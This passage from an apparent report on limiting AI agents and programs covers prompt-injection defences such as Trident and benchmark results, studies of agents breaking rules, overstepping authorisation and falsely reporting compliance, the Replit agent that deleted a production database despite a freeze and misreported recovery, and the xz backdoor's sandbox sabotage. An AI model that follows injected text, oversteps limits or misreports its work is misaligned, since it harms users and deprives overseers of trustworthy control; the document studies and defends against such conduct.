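The proof relies on the planner being able to respond only to the information it receives. If two versions of the email produce the same visible answers, the planner does the same thing, so there can't be more traces than possible sequences of answers. The invoice form has 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of visible answers, and it can also fail, which makes seven outcomes. The monitor counts 1 + 1.58 bits for the answers and 1 bit for reporting success or failure. The total of 3.58 bits allows 2^3.58 ≈ 12 outcomes, which is more than the seven possible.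 Each further answer can multiply the number of traces. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the trace.

The researchers checked their proofs by computer in the language Lean. The result holds no matter how badly the three models behave, as long as the monitor works as described and the tools correctly report where their data came from.

The bound is less reassuring for long tasks. Budgets typical of the simpler test runs, 19 bits for influence and 5 for feedback, already allow about 17 million traces. The formula also counts all traces equally, however harmful they are. One bit is enough to choose between a harmless action and a harmful one if the policy permits both, so the policy still determines the worst outcome.

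### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to decide what to do from the data it reads, so a system that fixes its plan in advance can do reasonably well there. Trident's developers built a harder test, ReplanInject, with 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 22 tasks the data settles a condition or choice, and in 18 it determines which actions the agent should take. In three, the user says only where to find the instructions, as in "do what this email says". In the last two, which serve as controls, the user names every action.

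Each task has two attacker goals and four styles of injection. The injected text may imitate the document's author, a system notice or an error message, or contain a request for a policy-writing model to grant more permissions. This gives 360 attacked runs, which the researchers repeated three times with each of four models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Attacks that succeeded against Trident if the user approved everything | Attacked tasks completed without a defence | Attacked tasks completed with Progent | Attacked tasks completed with Trident |
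|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 4.1% | 20.2% | 35.4% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 58.9% | 55.7% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 33.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.0% | 3.9% | 68.1% | 68.7% | 74.2% |

No attack succeeded against Trident when a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Real users are less careful, as Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue showed, so the column for a user who approves everything better indicates how well Trident protects an inattentive person. The figures in that column are still low. Trident requested approval about once per attacked run, and fewer than 9% of its requests showed the attacker's action.

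The researchers also designed attacks specifically against Trident. The most successful one presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had requested. With GPT-4.1, it worked in 10% of runs when the user approved everything and in none when the user rejected the attacker's actions. Another attack tried to overwhelm the user with approval requests, but it didn't increase the number of requests.

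Progent did much worse here than on AgentDojo. When the researchers approved every update, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The injected text reached the model that wrote the updates and could cause it to widen the policy. Between 5.8% and 11.9% of attacks succeeded without any approval request showing the attacker's action, so even a careful user could not have refused it.

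CaMeL stopped every attack but finished few tasks. With GPT-4.1, it completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its rules blocked a call only because it depended on untrusted data, though the call contained nothing from the attacker.

FIDES was similarly strict until the researchers let the user approve blocked actions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it then completed 75.2% of attacked tasks, compared with Trident's 64.4%. But it asked for approval more often, and 6.0% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything. In 90% of those runs, the planner had read text derived from untrusted data, and from then on only the user's review could stop an attack. With GPT-4.1, FIDES completed 36.6% of attacked tasks and Trident 54.2%.

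In one banking task, the user wants the cheapest equipment offer that can arrive by a certain date and asks the agent to pay the supplier's usual account. An attacker has added a different account to one offer. In three runs with GPT-4.1, the undefended agent paid the attacker every time and Progent did so twice. Trident paid the right supplier each time, because the planner took the account from past payments and was never given the attacker's number. In the run that the paper traces in detail, the monitor counted 10.8 bits of influence. It counted 6 of those bits only because the bank's reply contained a list whose length might have revealed something.

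Even without an attack, Trident reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed from about 86% to 61%. It also raised the cost per run from at most about $0.05 to between $0.10 and $0.24. The researchers examined 48 failed runs, which usually failed because the planner made a wrong choice or the data model gave a wrong answer. Only one failed because the planner needed text that Trident had hidden. Better models might therefore reverse much of the drop in completed tasks.

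### What the test leaves open

The researchers used older models because developers have trained newer ones to resist this kind of injection. With no defence added, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack on AgentDojo. The results are good evidence of what Trident adds to a model that attackers can fool, but they don't show how much it would add to the strongest models of late 2026. The same researchers designed both Trident and ReplanInject, and they tested CaMeL and FIDES with only two of the four models.

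We also learn little from the test about the information budgets, because the researchers set them too high to affect any run. The low attack rates came from hiding the text, enforcing the policy and asking the user. The researchers then replayed the recorded runs with a cap of 32 bits on each to estimate the effect of real budgets. For GPT-4.1, successful attacks fell from 4.1% to 3.1% and completed tasks from 54.2% to 49.0%. For the other models, successful attacks fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%, and completed tasks fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. The planner can see its remaining budget, so it might have asked fewer questions under a real cap.

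Someone also has to write the root policy, which the researchers did by hand. A gap in it can let an attack through. Only one attack on AgentDojo succeeded despite a careful simulated user. It was an instruction to visit a web page, which the root policy for Slack tasks allowed without approval. But detailed root policies made little difference on ReplanInject. With generic ones that allowed all reading and checked all writing, GPT-4.1 still completed 52.5% of attacked tasks, and 5.8% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything.

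The hardest requests are still those where the whole plan comes from the data, such as "do what this email says." On the three tasks of this kind, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything. Conseca's developers had run into the same problem a year earlier. The sender's instructions can't be told apart from an attacker's using the user's request, so no policy derived from that request can reliably separate them. The user can help by specifying details such as the event, the account and the largest acceptable payment. Otherwise, the user has to judge each action as it comes up.

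### Agents that write their own tools

Trident's planner works with a fixed set of tools, but agents can also write new ones, which might do things nobody considered when setting the limits. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that lets agents add tools without gaining new authority.

In L3M, a person writes a grant that lists what the agent may use, such as certain directories and websites. When the agent starts, the harness creates a token for each permission. Every function that accesses a file or the network requires the matching token, and the build process rejects code that would forge one, so an agent without a network token cannot express a network request.

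Suppose an agent needs to collect all the comments marked "TODO" in a large project. Normally the model would have to read the files one by one. In L3M, it can write a short Lean program that searches them all. Before adding the program to the agent's tools at the next start, the harness checks that it uses only approved building blocks, that it declares every kind of access it needs, and that the agent already holds the tokens for that access. The search program declares only file reading, so it couldn't send the files anywhere even if a prompt injection influenced its code.

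An L3M agent can also start other agents and choose their grants, so a model is again setting the limits for a task. The harness rejects any grant wider than the parent's own, and no agent can issue a grant to itself. The parent must also lend the new agent part of its own budget of model calls.

A program can use this to protect an agent that sorts bug reports. The program gives each report to a new agent with no access to the project or the network, and asks whether the report describes a particular fault. It turns the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes on only that word. A malicious report can still cause a wrong answer, but if the timing of the reply reveals nothing more, the report has at most log2 3 bits of influence, the same as the caterer's email had over the choice of vendor.

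Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of many individual checks, including the rule that a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's. They have not proved that the checks together make the whole system safe, or that the harness can load a malicious program without the program affecting the machine. Safety also depends on a sensible grant. If a person gives one agent both private source code and access to any website, L3M will let that agent send the code out.

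## Relying on a model's instructions and training

Under Ana's policy for fixing a failing test, the sandbox prevented the agent from writing to `tests`. She could instead have added "don't change the tests" to her request. The agent would probably have complied, but it would still have been able to change them. Her sentence would have been an unenforced rule, which is an instruction or trained principle that holds only if the model follows it.

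### Four kinds of unenforced rule

Developers can put rules in a system prompt, which is text that the harness gives the model before the user's first message. They can also put rules for coding agents in a project's instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), more than 40,000 open-source projects use `AGENTS.md`. Such a file doesn't confirm that the agent followed it, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

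Other rules come from training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. The company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

Before acting, a model can also check its plan by considering whether the user would approve, but its answer may depend on how the decision is presented. In *DelegationBench* (2026), the rate at which a single model chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points across equivalent presentations of the same decision. In Codex's Auto-review, by contrast, the harness blocks whatever the reviewing model refuses.

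A real binding takes effect before the danger arrives, can't be undone by the program, and relies on a check the program can't alter. The table applies these conditions to each kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | Is it in place before untrusted input? | Can it be undone during the task? | Does anything outside the model check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | The text normally stays, but later text can outweigh it | No |
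| Project instruction file | Usually | Yes, if the agent can edit the file | No |
| Trained principle | Yes | The training stays, but the model may apply it differently as the task goes on | No |
| Model's check of its own plan | Usually not, because the model has already read the input | Yes, the model can reach a different answer next time | No |

All four lack an independent check, so the same mistake or injected text that leads a model to propose a forbidden action can also lead it to decide that the rule doesn't apply.

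### How often agents break the rules

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office work in seven invented organisations. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent couldn't finish the job without breaking a rule. One payment, for example, needed two signatures and had only one. Nobody was available to help, so the agent should have done what it could, stopped and reported the problem.

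Agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when it appeared only in an internal document. The rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to finish the job and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early.

The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. Under this pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the text had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Agents' final reports were often unreliable too. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, falsely reported compliance after 12 of 19 violations, so a supervisor should check the tools' logs instead of the agent's account.

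Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Every scenario forced a conflict, so these rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary work. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, did test proprietary models. They based 286 short tasks on 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In one kind of failure, a user asks which emails could be deleted and the agent deletes some. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three harnesses, with 6,864 runs in total. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the harness.

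More reasoning barely changed the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask.

### Rules that fade during long tasks

Long tasks make rules harder to keep. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that return to an earlier kind of task after a long, harmless conversation. For example, a user might say at the start that the agent must ask before deleting any email, and much later tell it to carry on tidying the inbox. Across 103 scenarios, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs when the user repeated the rule, and in 12.4% when the rule appeared only earlier in the conversation.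 In short conversations, the rate was 1.0% whether or not the user repeated the rule.

The rule may also disappear from the text the model can read. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so the harness periodically replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to do what the rules forbade. The models never broke the rules while the rules were still in the conversation, but did so in 30% of runs after a summary.

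Chen examined 81 of the summarised conversations to find out why. No agent broke the rule in the 18 where the summary had kept it, but agents broke it in 40% of the 63 where the summary had dropped it. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when working from its own summaries, but in 53% when working from a DeepSeek model's. Chen kept the summaries very short, and longer ones preserved the rule more often.

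As a conversation gets longer, models seem to stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in 4,416 trials, using formatting rules because a program can check them exactly. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B hardly slipped. Gamage didn't test whether models stop following security rules at the same rate, but the pattern matters because most security rules are prohibitions. Someone who sees the incident number in every reply might wrongly assume that the agent is following all its other rules.

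*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found a similar split when it tested four coding agents on open-source projects' rules for AI contributions. Without reminders, the agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never followed the two rules that required restraint. This was partly because they opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. With reminders, they still never followed one of those two rules.

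Chen reduced violations to zero by putting the rule back after every summary, and found that the rule did not fade when it was in the system prompt, which harnesses usually don't summarize. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that Anthropic's models overstepped a sandbox's boundary much less often, though still sometimes, when they were told where the boundary lay and what the sandbox's rules were.

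Turning the rules into checks outside the model can also help. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test of ContextCov, a tool that does this for the rules in `AGENTS.md`. Compliance was 88.3% with the tool and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

### The Replit code freeze

Failures like these also happen outside laboratories. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 498 user reports of agents going beyond the scope of a task, and 276 of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking.

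The best-known case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build software with an AI agent. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent deleted a production database, which holds a product's real data, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. It also reportedly fabricated test results.

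The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what went wrong.

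Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible", in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases. It also improved its system for restoring data and added a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live software.

Separating the development database from the real one is the most important change because it doesn't rely on the agent's obedience. During the freeze, the agent had been told to leave the data alone but could still delete it. An agent that can reach only the development database can't delete the real one, whatever it concludes about its instructions. A planning-only mode is as reliable only if the harness blocks changes while the mode is on. Better restoration doesn't prevent deletions, but it makes them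 much less damaging.

Giving the agent another instruction may not work once something has gone wrong. In some of the incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), users tried and failed to redirect the agent, and the behaviour ended only when someone acted outside the conversation.

### A small failure rate over many actions

A model that almost always follows a rule can still be likely to break it at some point, just as repeated attempts can get an attacker past a judge that rarely errs. If p is the chance of a failure in one action, and the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance of at least one in n actions is

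1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model fails on 0.1% of its actions, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. For 100 actions it is about 10%. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 actions, the model could fail at most about once in 100,000 actions.

But failures often share a cause. If a summary drops a rule, for example, every later action in that task may break it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 6,541 sets of changes that coding agents had made to 268 projects. The agents followed the instructions in project files more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or almost never.

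Suppose the rule disappears in 1% of tasks, and the agent breaks it in 10% of its actions in those tasks and never in the others. The average failure rate is still 0.1% (1% of 10%), but the chance that a task of 1,000 actions contains a failure is now only about 1%, instead of 63%. When a task does go wrong, it contains about 100 failures. This may be better if the first failure does all the damage, as when the agent deletes the only copy of a database, but it is worse if the damage adds up, as with payments.

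The average failure rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the risk. If 0.1% of actions fail on average, the chance of at least one failure in a task of 1,000 actions could be as low as 0.1%, when all the actions in a task fail together or not at all. It could be as high as 100%, when every task contains exactly one failure.

Shen and colleagues prove a minimum risk that holds even if violations aren't independent. If the chance of a violation at the next action is always at least ε, whatever has happened in the task so far, then the chance of at least one violation in n actions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For example, if the chance at each action never falls below 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 actions is at least 63%. The result gives no useful minimum in the example of the missing rule, because most tasks there carry no risk.

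A second model is also a weaker safeguard when its errors have the same causes as the first model's. If an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of its actions and a reviewer independently misses a tenth of those violations, undetected violations occur in 0.01% of actions. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misreads the rule in the same way, the figure could remain at 0.1%. When thousands of people use one model, a situation it handles badly can cause the same failure for many of them at once.

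Small tests can't rule out a violation rate of 0.1%. Chen saw no violations in 189 runs with the rule in view, but a model with a 0.1% violation rate would pass that test about 83% of the time. A developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Ten tasks with 300 actions each wouldn't be enough, because the actions within a task aren't independent.

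### What training can do that an enforcer can't

Unenforced rules are still necessary because an enforcer has no exact test for whether a permitted message is false, cruel or unwise. A well-trained model often avoids writing such a message.

Training also helps when the right action depends on what the user meant. In *DelegationBench*, for example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is reasonable. The request could also mean deleting it permanently, which is riskier. A developer could block permanent deletion, but somebody still has to judge which files the user might miss, and no list written in advance can cover every folder.

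A model may respect a limit even when a developer has configured it badly. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible, yet the agents avoided them in about four-fifths of runs. A kernel enforces only the policy it receives, so if Ana forgot to make `tests` read-only, it would let an agent change the tests. An agent that understood her purpose might still leave them alone.

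Principles reinforced in training also seem more durable than a company's own rules. In Chen's experiments, summaries raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of broader safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. That is a strong argument for training. However, *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that agents' refusals of harmful requests changed unpredictably as the text they had to read grew longer. Anthropic divides the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood.

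Developers should therefore enforce every rule they can express as a condition on actions, and use instructions for the rest. Ana can have the sandbox protect her tests and payment key. But the sandbox can't stop the agent from writing code that merely passes the test, so she should forbid that in her request and still read the changes.

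## Deciding when someone else must enforce the limit

Ana's sandbox policy protects her tests only because OpenAI built a harness that applies it. Similarly, people who run arping rely on Habets to have kept the call to pledge. With self-binding, the user always has to trust whoever wrote or shipped the limit. A user or administrator should want external enforcement as well if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

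- Could the author be hostile? An author who wants a program to steal files will leave out the limit or write one that permits the theft.
- Can the bound party lift the limit? A sandbox doesn't bind a coding agent that can get its harness to rerun a blocked command outside it.
- Do the author and the user want different things? A company that sells usage data might write a careful policy for its photo editor and still allow connections to its own data-collection server.
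- Could an attacker target the kernel? Pledge, seccomp and Landlock all rely on the kernel, so an intruder who takes it over escapes them.
- Can harm add up across programs? Ten payment agents with a daily limit of $8,000 each can lose $80,000 in a day without any of them exceeding its limit.
- Does the danger lie in something the program must be allowed to do? An email assistant has to write to clients, and a rule about recipients won't stop it from insulting them.

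### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a widely used compression package containing a command, `xz`, and a library, liblzma, which other programs can load. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless changes in October 2021. The next year, accounts that were probably fake complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over control. Jia Tan could change the source code directly by the end of 2022 and published their first release in March 2023.

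On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor in liblzma. On Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other systems, OpenSSH's server loaded that library because the distributors had modified the server to work with systemd. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on such a machine without logging in. Andres Freund discovered it and published a warning on 29 March. By then it had reached Debian's development versions and a test release of Fedora.

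Jia Tan had also interfered with the program's own sandbox. The `xz` command had just gained support for Landlock. Before building it, the build system compiled a small test program to find out whether the machine supported Landlock, and left the sandbox out if this failed. In a change dated 26 February, Jia Tan replaced the check with one whose test program included these lines:

```c
#include <sys/prctl.h>
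.
void my_sandbox(void)
```

The dot isn't valid C, so the test program could never compile and the build always left Landlock out. In the mailing list discussion *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, sjw (2024) posted the change and noted that the test failed silently unless the person building `xz` had explicitly required the sandbox. In the same discussion, Velvindron (2024) published the record that lists Jia Tan as the author of the change.

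The dot was easy to miss. Jia Tan had described the change as a fix for systems with incomplete Landlock support, and the release notes for version 5.6.1 gave the same explanation. A participant in *Sourceware mitigating and preventing the next xz-backdoor* observed that it is also normal for a test program not to compile on a machine without Landlock. Users wouldn't have noticed either, because `xz` deliberately keeps running without a sandbox on kernels that can't provide one. Collin defends this choice in his review of the project's changes, published on the project's website, Tukaani.

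Collin removed the dot on 30 March. In his note on the repair, *CMake* (Collin, 2024), he wrote of the check, "It never enabled it." According to the release notes from XZ Utils (2026), someone had sabotaged the detection code. A single dot can't prove intent, but the person who added it had released the backdoor two days before adding it.

The sabotage probably affected few people. It was only in version 5.6.1's file for CMake, one of the project's two build systems. Sjw couldn't reproduce the fault with the other system, Autotools, and knew of no Linux distribution that built `xz` with CMake.

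A working sandbox wouldn't have stopped the backdoor, because the sandbox confined the `xz` command and the backdoor ran inside OpenSSH's server. Cox therefore suspects that Jia Tan was preparing something else, but can't tell what. Salaün calls the sabotage "a clear sign that Landlock disturbs attackers". The sabotage suggests that this attacker wanted the sandbox gone, but not that Landlock had obstructed the attack on OpenSSH.

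The case shows that whoever controls a program's source code also controls its self-imposed limit, and can remove it with one character. Signing the release doesn't prevent this. In *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirms that the attacker, Jia Tan, created and signed both affected releases, so the signatures correctly identified who had made them.

An administrator who attempted a forbidden action under a CMake build of version 5.6.1 would have discovered that the sandbox was missing, but not that there was a backdoor. Protection against the backdoor had to come from outside both programs. For example, a firewall that allowed OpenSSH connections only from a company's own network would have stopped outsiders from sending the hidden commands.

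### Who should write the policy?

On Linux, administrators most often restrict programs with SELinux or AppArmor. Both provide mandatory access control, which means that the administrator sets a policy that programs and ordinary users can't override. SELinux attaches labels to processes and files, and its rules state what a process with one label may do to a file with another. AppArmor's rules name files by their paths. For a decompressor installed as `/usr/bin/unpack`, an AppArmor policy might look like this:

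```text
/usr/bin/unpack {
  include <abstractions/base>
  /usr/bin/unpack mr,
  owner /home/*/downloads/** rw,
}
```

The first two rules let the program load itself and the system files that most programs need. The last lets it read and write the user's own files in `downloads`. These rules would protect Ana's `.profile` even if an attacker had written the decompressor. But an intruder could still change everything in her `downloads` folder, because the last rule has to cover the whole folder when the administrator can't predict which archive she will open or where she will unpack it.

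Salaün objects to this kind of broad policy. In his example of a built-in limit, an image viewer restricts itself to its cache and the picture the user has just asked to see. Developers can test such a limit along with the rest of the program, and users don't have to write anything. Anderson reports that earlier attempts to confine applications with administrators' tools had mixed success, depending on how well the desired policy fitted the tool.

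An external policy can confine a program that can't be trusted to limit itself. AppArmor's *Where Do LSMs Fit?* points out that some applications are malicious, and that a program under an administrator's policy can't loosen its own confinement even after an attacker takes it over. Outsiders can also inspect the policy. According to AppArmor's *AppArmor vs SELinux*, even non-experts can usually review an AppArmor policy, because it is readable text. SELinux policies are harder to follow because they have many thousands of rules, but an analyst can check them without running the machine.

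Brimhall, Garrard and colleagues explain that ordinary Unix permissions make a computer's security hard to audit because no central authority sets them, and that this was one reason for developing mandatory access control. Self-imposed limits have the same drawback. To know what 200 programs can do, an administrator would have to study the source code of each one.

In 1998 Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency, where SELinux originated, made a more basic objection. Their paper, *The Inevitability of Failure*, called it a "flawed assumption" that applications could provide adequate security with the mechanisms of mainstream operating systems. Landlock and pledge answer part of this objection because the kernel enforces the limit, but the application still decides whether to request it.

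Administrators can also correct an external policy themselves, whereas they may have to wait for the developer to fix a built-in one. In July 2025 an update to Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 made its kernel report a version of Landlock that it didn't fully support. When people ran `xz` from another distribution in a container on such a machine, `xz` requested a control that the kernel lacked, received an error and failed to run. Raiskup (2025), in *Consider building with --disable-sandbox*, asked Fedora to consider removing the sandbox from its version of `xz` because the failure was breaking package builds.

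Collin wrote a workaround, which Fedora added to its package. In his note on the patch, he ruled out a command-line option for turning the sandbox off, because users weren't meant to notice the sandbox. Omitting the option is reasonable for a limit that should always apply, but it left users with no simple way to run the program until a new build arrived. The episode shows that distributors can remove a built-in limit for honest reasons.

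AppArmor's documentation wasn't written in reply to Salaün, but it acknowledges much of what he says. Someone has to write and maintain an external policy, which gives little protection if it is too loose and breaks programs if it is too strict. The two sides are mostly concerned with different dangers. The developer can usually write the better policy if the developer is honest and the program has bugs, but when the developer might be dishonest, even a broad external policy is better than a precise one the developer can remove. Salaün presents Landlock as an additional layer to use alongside the older systems.

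### Remedies and what they depend on

External enforcement transfers trust to another party, so it's worth checking what that party has to do correctly.

| Reason for external enforcement | Suitable remedy | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The author may be hostile | Administrator policy | The administrator writes a narrow policy, and the kernel enforces it |
| The bound party can lift the limit | Narrow credentials | The service that issued them refuses everything outside their scope |
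| The author's interests differ from the user's | Network proxy | The proxy sees all the program's traffic and understands what each request does |
| The kernel may be the target | Virtual machine | The software that runs it keeps the program inside and shares only the chosen files |
| Harm adds up across programs | Check at the receiving service | The service recognises which programs act for the same customer and keeps one total |
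| The danger lies in permitted content | Human approval | The reviewer sees the exact content, understands it and pays attention |

More than one remedy may suit a program. A hostile program that might also attack the kernel belongs in a virtual machine, for instance.

#### Virtual machines

An intruder who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the machine. But some protections may depend on that kernel. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and only two would survive an agent gaining full control inside it.

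Shared files weaken the separation. Salaün thinks a virtual machine makes sense when it shares little with the host computer, because the host can't determine why the software inside is using a shared file. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. But a link inside the folder might point to a file outside it, so Anthropic advises developers to follow links to their destination before checking whether the path is allowed.

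#### Proxies and credentials

A network proxy can enforce rules that would make no sense at a lower level. Some agents use websites by clicking and typing, and a click at a certain position could post a comment or delete a project. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site.

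A system called ceLLMate applies such rules to the messages the browser sends to the website. A request to post a comment differs from a request to delete a project, whatever clicks the agent used to make it. The website's developers have to describe what the messages mean, so the user depends on those descriptions being right.

Narrow credentials remain effective even if a program escapes its sandbox. If an agent's database login permits only reading, the database will reject a deletion no matter where the request comes from. Cowork's virtual machine gets a login token for a single session, and Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login. This protection disappears if the agent can find a more powerful credential elsewhere on the computer.

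#### Harm across several programs

Two sets of permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two phone apps, one that can read Gmail login details and one that can use the internet. Together they can send the details to an attacker, which neither could do alone.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations among a company's agents before anyone uses them. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can exchange messages, provided that their permissions together span enough of the company. It measures the distance between two resources as

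F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth in the company's structure of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If the resources share only the company as a whole, D is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. If they belong to the same department, D is 1 and the distance is between 0.125 and 0.25. A link between departments therefore always scores higher than a link within one. The company draws an arrow only if the largest distance between the two agents' relevant permissions reaches its chosen threshold.

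Following the arrows shows which permissions an agent might be able to use through others. It can also reveal an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. The method only identifies arrangements for a person to review and doesn't block anything. An arrow also doesn't mean that one agent can control another.

Ji and colleagues built an enforcer called SEAgent for this problem. Someone labels the agents, tools and databases, and SEAgent tracks how information moves between them. It then allows an action, blocks it or asks the user, according to rules that the models can't change. In a smart home, for example, a rule could stop a guest's message from making an agent unlock the front door.

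No attack in the researchers' tests succeeded against SEAgent, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But the design assumes that the tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them to, so the result doesn't cover a hostile tool or an agent that deletes files because it goes too far in carrying out a task.

For payments, the simplest place to check the total is the bank. Suppose the ten agents with daily limits of $8,000 all pay from one account. If the bank limits the account to $20,000 a day, the company can lose no more than that in a day, even if an attacker takes over all ten harnesses. This works only if no agent has a credential that can raise the bank's limit.

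#### Human approval

When the danger lies in the content, a person can judge it. But approval works best for a few important decisions, because people soon stop reading frequent prompts. The reviewer should see the final email or payment, because the agent's summary may be wrong. According to Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users let actions proceed automatically about twice as often as new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work for edits a user can undo, but it can't stop a payment that has already gone out.

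### Why layers combine safely

An external limit and a self-imposed one can apply to the same program. Let A_out be the set of actions that the external policy allows, and A_self the set that the program's own policy allows. If an action runs only when both allow it, the permitted actions are

A_out ∩ A_self ⊆ A_out

The symbol ∩ means the actions in both sets. A self-imposed limit can therefore narrow an external one but never widen it. Linux combines its security modules this way, according to AppArmor, so an operation can proceed only if both AppArmor and Landlock allow it.

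Suppose the decompressor's Landlock rules allow writing only to `out`, and the administrator's AppArmor policy allows writing anywhere in `downloads`. With both in force, the program can write only to `out`. If a hostile developer removes the Landlock rules, the program can write anywhere in `downloads`, but it still can't write to Ana's `.profile`. The administrator's protection doesn't depend on the developer, and an honest developer can add stricter limits.

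Layered limits also help when an attack outlasts a single run. In Salaün's example, the login session and the launching program also limit the image viewer. A malicious picture could leave a second attack in the cache that stops the viewer from limiting itself at the next launch, but that attack couldn't remove the two outer limits. Trident's root policy similarly bounds whatever a model writes for a particular task.

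The guarantee fails if one layer can override another. Some harnesses run a command if either the sandbox permits it or a person approves an exception, so adding approval expands the set of possible actions. Anyone adding a layer should check that it can't authorise what another layer has blocked.

An outer layer can also accidentally disable an inner one. Many container systems use seccomp to block system calls that aren't on an approved list, and Landlock's calls were initially missing from those lists. A program that continued without its sandbox would have run under the container's limit alone. The formula still holds because the program can't exceed the outer limit, but the program has more power than its developer intended. Developers can catch this by repeating their test of a forbidden action inside the container.

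Layers of protection can fail together if they depend on the same component. Landlock, seccomp and AppArmor all run in one kernel, so a single kernel flaw may defeat all three. A virtual machine adds a barrier that doesn't rely on that kernel.

### A decision table for four programs

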